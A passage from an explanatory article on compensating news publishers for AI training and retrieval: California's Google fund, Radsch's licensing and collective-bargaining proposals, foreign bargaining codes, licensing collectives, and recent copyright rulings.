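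Common Dreams reported that some people disliked both the deal and the bill. In a commentary that CalMatters published opposite Radsch's, a media advocate argued that the bill would favor large outlets and reward clickbait. Radsch (2024) conceded part of this in testimony supporting a similar bill in Oregon, writing that laws which value news by referral traffic or advertising will generally favor larger outlets. But she added that it "is not a bad thing" for large news organizations to benefit, because they employ thousands of people and pay for expensive investigations. The testimony is dated April 23, 2024, but it discusses court rulings from April 2025, so the year is probably a mistake.

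This is consistent with her criticism of bilateral deals, which she opposes because they leave most publishers with nothing. She had made the same point about large outlets to California's senators in 2023. The complaint about clickbait also became much weaker when Wicks changed the bill to base payments on headcount instead of links or traffic, as Rebuild Local News had urged.

The deal nevertheless set aside a larger share for small outlets than the bill did. It reserved 12 percent of the fund, about $3 million a year on average, for newsrooms with five or fewer journalists in underserved areas. The bill guaranteed its smallest recipients only 1 percent, which would have been worth $740,000 a year if the platforms had paid $74 million annually, as Google did in Canada. Small outlets might have received more than the minimum under the bill, but a publisher with three reporters had good reason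 to prefer the deal.

### What newsrooms had received by late 2026

In May 2025 Newsom proposed cutting the state's first payment from $30 million to $10 million because of a budget deficit. Google had agreed only to match state money, so it reduced its own first payment from $15 million to $10 million (CalMatters, 2025), and the first-year fund fell from $45 million to $20 million. If a law or an arbitration award had required Google's payment, the state's deficit would not have allowed the company to reduce it.

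The fund also had trouble finding an administrator. The University of California, Berkeley, was supposed to run it but backed out, according to KQED. The State Library was supposed to take over, but in September 2025 lawmakers gave the fund to the Governor's Office of Business and Economic Development (GO-Biz). They approved the state's $10 million at the same time and let GO-Biz decide how to spend it, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Approves $10 Million for Google News Partnership* (2025). Newsom's January 2026 budget proposal included no further money. The final budget added $20 million for two more years, which Google agreed to match, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces $20 million in grant funding matched by Google* (2026).

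The program, by then called the California Civic Media Program, announced its first awards in November 2026, more than two years after the deal. It awarded $18.75 million to 214 news organizations, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Applauds $18.75 Million for 214 California Newsrooms* (2026). Grants range from $20,000 to $250,000 and average about $88,000. As of November 23, the state had not finalized the grant agreements, so newsrooms may not have received the money yet. The original schedule called for $65 million in 2025 and 2026 combined. If Google matches the new state money in full, the fund will reach $60 million, less than half of the $125 million first promised.

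The awards did reach many of the publishers that AI companies ignore. More than 60 percent of the chosen newsrooms have fewer than ten employees, and nearly 30 percent belong to an ethnic media network. Song (2026) reported in *California Civic Media Program* that *The Korea Daily* in Los Angeles received an award. Free Press, an advocacy group that criticized the 2024 deal, welcomed the program's rules in *California's Civic Media Program Marks Significant Progress Over Past Efforts* (2026) but asked for more improvements. On the narrow question of who gets paid, the fund has done better than the center's statement suggested it would.

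The center's worry about conflicts of interest has become more relevant because the program replaced the headcount formula with competitive grants. The governor's business office, GO-Biz, now oversees money for newsrooms that cover the governor. The program has some safeguards, since the James B. McClatchy Foundation, a California nonprofit, ran the selection and the advisory board meets in public. But that board includes the *Los Angeles Times*' general counsel and the publisher of *Monterey County Weekly*, according to GO-Biz's *California Civic Media Program*, so people from the news industry still help write the guidelines for newsroom grants.

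The AI accelerator seems to have disappeared. In 2025, KQED's *Journalists’ Union* described what the accelerator "would have supplied", and the GO-Biz page on the program covers only newsroom grants. Google was to continue its existing programs at more than $10 million a year, according to the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (2025).

In September 2026 Newsom signed a separate law that gives local news organizations tax credits for employing journalists, starting with the 2027 tax year. Peck (2026), in *California invests in local news*, reported that the credits should bring newsrooms more than $200 million over five years. That is far more than the Google fund is likely to pay. The law also ties public money to journalism jobs, as the center had wanted the CJPA to do with the platforms' money. But the credits reduce state revenue, so California's taxpayers bear the cost.

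## What would Radsch put in place of separate deals, and would it work?

Radsch wants AI companies to pay publishers when building a model, when improving it and when using current news to answer questions. Radsch proposed this in the 2024 brief as an alternative to pricing news based on the readers a platform sends to publishers. A publisher could charge more for a commercial training license than for access to single articles. AI companies could also bid for particular material, such as breaking news or coverage of one region, as advertisers bid for space on web pages.

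The brief calculates only one price, the Reddit benchmark. Radsch put it at 83 cents per daily user by dividing users by dollars instead of dollars by users. At the correct rate of $1.20, a newspaper with 100,000 daily readers would earn $120,000 a year instead of $83,000. But audience size is a poor guide to how useful a publisher's text is to a model. Sag (2025) also points out in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* that Reddit doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts, so Google was probably paying for reliable access more than for permission to copy.

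Radsch tells publishers to be realistic about how much they can earn from a single AI answer. She cites an estimate that answering a search query with a language model must cost well under half a cent for Google's search business to stay profitable. If an AI company spent a tenth of that half cent on content and split it equally among five publishers, a local paper whose work appeared in 100,000 answers a month would earn $10 a month. Computing costs have changed since that estimate, but at similar rates, only publishers whose work appeared in an enormous number of answers would earn a meaningful amount.

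### How the proposals would operate

Under a statutory license, Congress would let AI companies use publishers' work without permission but require them to pay a regulated rate. Radsch told The Capitol Forum that states can't create one because copyright is federal law. In the Brookings commentary, she prefers a version with an opt-out that would let publishers leave and negotiate their own deals. The license would cover all other publishers automatically, and a three-person newsroom could collect payment without hiring a lawyer.

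India's government proposed a stricter version in December 2025, described in Plagiarism Today's *Is Compulsory Licensing for AI the Future?* (2025). Developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, rights holders could not refuse, and collection societies would collect a fixed percentage of AI revenue. The Copyright Alliance (2026), an American group that represents rights holders, objected that such a license takes away owners' control, pays the same for works of unequal value and is expensive to administer.

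An opt-out would address the first objection but weaken the scheme. News Corp reportedly gets about $50 million a year from OpenAI and would stay only if the scheme paid more. If the best-known publishers left, AI companies would have less reason to accept a generous rate for the rest, and those leading publishers would keep making confidential deals.

Radsch's main alternative is collective bargaining. Competitors that agree on a price risk breaking antitrust law, so she wants lawmakers to protect publishers that negotiate as a group, and states could help. The center also suggests extended collective licensing, which Nordic countries have long used. It lets an organization that represents many rights holders license the work of nonmembers too.

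The other proposals, summarized by the Open Markets Institute, would make either system fairer. AI companies would disclose deal terms, prices and the data they use, and crawlers would have to identify themselves. Developers would build systems that detect which sources an answer relied on and pay those sources accordingly. Any scheme would have to admit small, regional and non-English publishers, a requirement Radsch compares to the must-carry rules that make cable companies carry local television stations. Disclosure would help publishers judge offers, but those that get none would still need a license or a bargaining law.

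### Is an article like a song?

Radsch models her proposal on the music industry. In the United States, societies such as ASCAP sell blanket licenses covering huge numbers of songs and divide the money according to what gets played, so songwriters don't have to track down every radio station that plays their work. The industry also charges differently for different uses, as Radsch wants publishers to do.

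The arrangement has drawbacks even in music. Ebin and Reitman describe a system of blanket licenses and uniform prices with almost no price competition. Uniform prices suit news badly, because a six-month investigation could earn the same as a rewritten press release of equal length. Regulated terms don't end disputes either. Levy, Mustico and colleagues discussed compulsory licensing in *No Advanced Permission Required* (2024) after music publishers and Spotify fell out over the terms of one such license.

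Copyright also protects news less than it protects songs, because it covers wording and not facts. A chatbot can report a city's budget vote from any outlet that rewrote the original story, but a radio station can't substitute a paraphrase for a hit song. Radsch replies that many facts would be unavailable if a journalist had not spent money, or risked injury, to gather them. That is a good reason to pay journalists, but American copyright law doesn't protect facts, however much effort it took to find them.

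Sag objects that nobody can count the "plays" when a company trains a model. Any single work is a negligible part of the training data, and even *The New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to produce the 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, used to train Meta's Llama 3. Developers therefore need far more text than the big publishers can sell them, and they could never negotiate with the millions of people who own the rest.

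A collective would avoid those negotiations but would still have to divide the money. Since no reliable method shows which works influenced an answer, Sag thinks the collective would have to pay everyone equally, including people who once wrote a social media post. If it had $1 billion a year and 100 million claimants, each would get $10, and ASCAP doesn't write checks for less than $100. Sag expects only large rights holders, which already have deals, to receive anything.

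This is a serious problem for a license covering the whole internet. A license limited to professional news would have thousands of recipients instead of millions, and AI companies could pay them based on how many journalists they employ, as California's abandoned bill would have done. The payments would then subsidize reporting and no longer reflect how much each article contributed. Congress could decide this is worthwhile, but it would have to explain why reporters should get paid and novelists shouldn't.

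Sag accepts that retrieval is different, because a company can record which documents its software fetched, and the software's answers may quote or closely paraphrase them. He sees a case for licenses for retrieval. Radsch's view that retrieval is worthless without a trained model is a reason to pay for both, but it doesn't show how to split the payment for training among publishers. One solution would be to set the royalty high enough to reflect both uses and distribute it according to retrieval, which companies can measure. Publishers whose old articles helped train a model but never appear in its answers would lose out.

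### What happened in Australia and Canada?

The center says collective bargaining has worked in Canada and Australia. Both countries passed bargaining codes for search and social media, and Radsch suggested in 2024 that such codes could also cover AI companies above a certain size.

Australia's 2021 code lets an arbitrator choose between the two sides' final offers, but only for platforms the government has designated. Google and Meta avoided designation, and so arbitration, by signing confidential contracts with publishers, mostly the kind of separate deal Radsch criticizes. Rod Sims, who chaired the competition regulator that designed the code, estimated the contracts at more than A$200 million a year. News Corp, Nine and Seven West Media all got deals, and regional newspapers won some by negotiating through their association, Country Press Australia. Meta refused to negotiate with others,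 including the public broadcaster SBS, and said in March 2024 that it would not renew its contracts.

Canada's 2023 law came closer to what she wants. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year into a common fund in return for an exemption from bargaining with individual publishers. Private broadcasters can receive at most 30 percent and the public broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada at most 7 percent, which leaves at least 63 percent for newspapers and online outlets. Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada in August 2023, and publishers lost the readers who had come from those platforms.

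An AI company facing a similar law could stop retrieving news. This would hurt it more than it hurt Meta, because a chatbot that can't discuss current events is a worse product. But the company could drop one small country, or a few hundred local papers, without most users noticing. A bargaining code for AI would need a ban on retaliation like the one in the California bill. It would also need to make companies pay for training, because they can't easily remove what a model has already learned.

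### Can publishers manage without a new law?

More than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms launched the Internet Licensing Collective in November 2026, according to *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026). The nonprofit began in 2025 as the RSL Collective. Its first commercial customer is Yahoo, for an AI search tool called Scout.

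Under the terms Guaglione (2026) describes in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, Yahoo pays one blanket fee, tied to revenue, for access to the members' content. A publisher's share depends on how Scout uses its work and whether Scout credits it, so supplying detailed election results earns more than confirming a fact. Publishers of all sizes can take part. On the same day, the consultancy Mather Economics used an economic model to estimate that collective licensing could bring publishers 15 to 35 percent of AI companies' revenue. The collective won't disclose what Yahoo actually pays.

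Yahoo was also an unusually willing buyer. It publishes news itself and had backed the collective's licensing standard from the start, as Engadget's *Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and more are adopting a new licensing standard* shows. The agreement shows that a collective can write workable rules for retrieval, but not that OpenAI or Google would agree to pay under them.

The DPCMO, the Danish collective that joined ProRata, negotiates for nearly all the country's publishers, so AI companies can't easily play one paper off against another. The Reuters Institute reports that the collective reached interim agreements with Google, Bing and three smaller search engines over the snippets they display. It has no such agreement with OpenAI. Karen Rønde, who runs the collective, said that OpenAI and Google, which makes Gemini, did not dispute having trained on Danish articles but would not pay. Many technology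 companies also declined voluntary mediation or arbitration. In February 2026, the Danish publishers announced a lawsuit against OpenAI.

Publishers can therefore solve the problem of too many negotiations by themselves, but they can't make a company buy what it already has. Buyers can also get data from brokers who scrape websites and resell it. *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price* (Pachal, 2026) cites an estimate that this market is worth about $1 billion. Google is also expanding its own payment program for publishers, according to *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026). Some companies' refusal to deal with a united industry supports Radsch's case for legislation much better than other companies' agreement to do so.

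### Would mandatory payment shut out small AI companies?

A license fee that Google would barely notice could ruin a startup, so large AI companies might welcome one. In *Anticompetitive Acquiescence in AI Content Licensing*, Lemley and Noti-Victor (2025) suggest that these companies may be paying for content they could legally use for free because paying raises their rivals' costs.

Radsch would exempt companies below a certain size from AI licensing requirements, much as the European Union places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there. Exempt companies could scrape articles and sell them to large ones unless the threshold were combined with her proposal to stop resellers from evading publishers' terms. A royalty based on revenue, like Yahoo's, would avoid a sudden jump in costs at the threshold, because a startup with no sales would owe nothing and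 its payments would rise as its revenue grew.

The royalty rate matters as much as the threshold. PYMNTS describes an economic report that favors a statutory license with "a modest royalty" and estimates that it would produce about $14 billion more in annual welfare than the next best policy. The royalty is meant to pay creators enough to keep them producing, but not more than that. Radsch also wants payment for the journalism companies have already used, which would require a higher rate and put more pressure on smaller developers.

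García's compulsory license is meant to help startups. An AI company could have exclusive rights to a publisher's archive for perhaps six months. After that, any other developer could license the same archive at a rate set by a public body such as the Copyright Royalty Board, which already sets music royalties. The rate would deliberately be worse for publishers than a negotiated one, to encourage them to sell to several companies from the beginning.

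This would do little for the publishers Radsch is most concerned about, because a publisher with no deal would never trigger the license. It might not affect many large publishers either. García describes current contracts as exclusive, but News Corp sells to both OpenAI and Meta, and Axel Springer's OpenAI contract was not exclusive. Fagan (2026) would also keep a standard license as a fallback for when publishers are likely to withdraw valuable material and bargaining can't prevent it. Radsch's version is much broader because she wants the license to pay newsrooms as well as keep their content available.

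### What have the courts decided?

If American courts decide that training is fair use, AI companies won't need publishers' permission and will have little reason to buy it. Publishers will then have only convenient access to sell for training, unless Congress requires AI companies to pay.

Radsch's view that a working license market weakens the fair use defense rests on one of its four factors, harm to the market for the work. If other companies pay for articles, a company that copies them for free is avoiding a purchase. The Copyright Alliance (2026) made a similar argument in an October brief supporting the plaintiffs suing OpenAI. The objection is that this argument is circular, since a publisher loses a license fee only if the law required a license. Two federal judges in California accepted this objection to counting lost training fees in June 2025, in cases about books used by Anthropic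 and Meta. Both found the training to be fair use, though EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes that they ruled on the facts of each case.

Rights holders won the first appeal on September 29, 2026, when the Third Circuit held that ROSS Intelligence, a startup, had infringed Thomson Reuters' copyright by using its summaries of legal points to train a legal search tool. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and emphasized that ROSS wanted to compete directly with Thomson Reuters. ROSS's tool returned passages from judges' opinions and wrote nothing new, so OpenAI can argue that a chatbot is different. Publishers can reply that chatbots compete with them too. Pachal quotes an internal document in which the head of ChatGPT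 called OpenAI's products "largely substitutive, period."

The decision does not bind the New York court hearing the publishers' case against OpenAI and Microsoft. That court had yet to rule on fair use in early November, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. The publishers argue that neither training nor retrieval is fair use. The Justice Department told the court that training is fair use, but conceded that an output that reconstructs a copyrighted work may not be transformative (different enough in purpose or character to favor fair use). If the court agrees with the department, publishers could demand payment for some answers but would need Congress to act to get anything for training.

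Copyright claims generally expire after three years, which could protect companies that copied articles long ago. Radsch's more ambitious theory, which she described to The Capitol Forum, is that each answer an AI system gives might count as a new violation because the system uses the trained model again. No American court has adopted this theory. A publisher would probably have to show that the model itself contains a copy of its work, or that the answer reproduces protected wording. A Munich court accepted the first argument for song lyrics in November 2025, when it ruled against OpenAI after finding that its models had memorized them. Models memorize much less of most news articles than of a famous song.

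Radsch was wrong when she said on the same call that the EU's exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, does not allow commercial use. Article 3 of the 2019 copyright directive covers only scientific research by research organizations and cultural institutions. But Article 4 lets anyone, including a company, copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that right, for example through a machine-readable notice on a website.

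European publishers therefore have a right to refuse, but they must opt out to use it, and lawyers still disagree about how far Article 4 covers generative AI. The Danish publishers' complaint depends partly on this right, since they allege that OpenAI gave them no way to opt out until at least the summer of 2023. Where the exception applies, a small publisher that never posted an opt-out notice may have no claim to payment. Under a statutory license, that publisher would receive payment even if it hadn't known about the notice.
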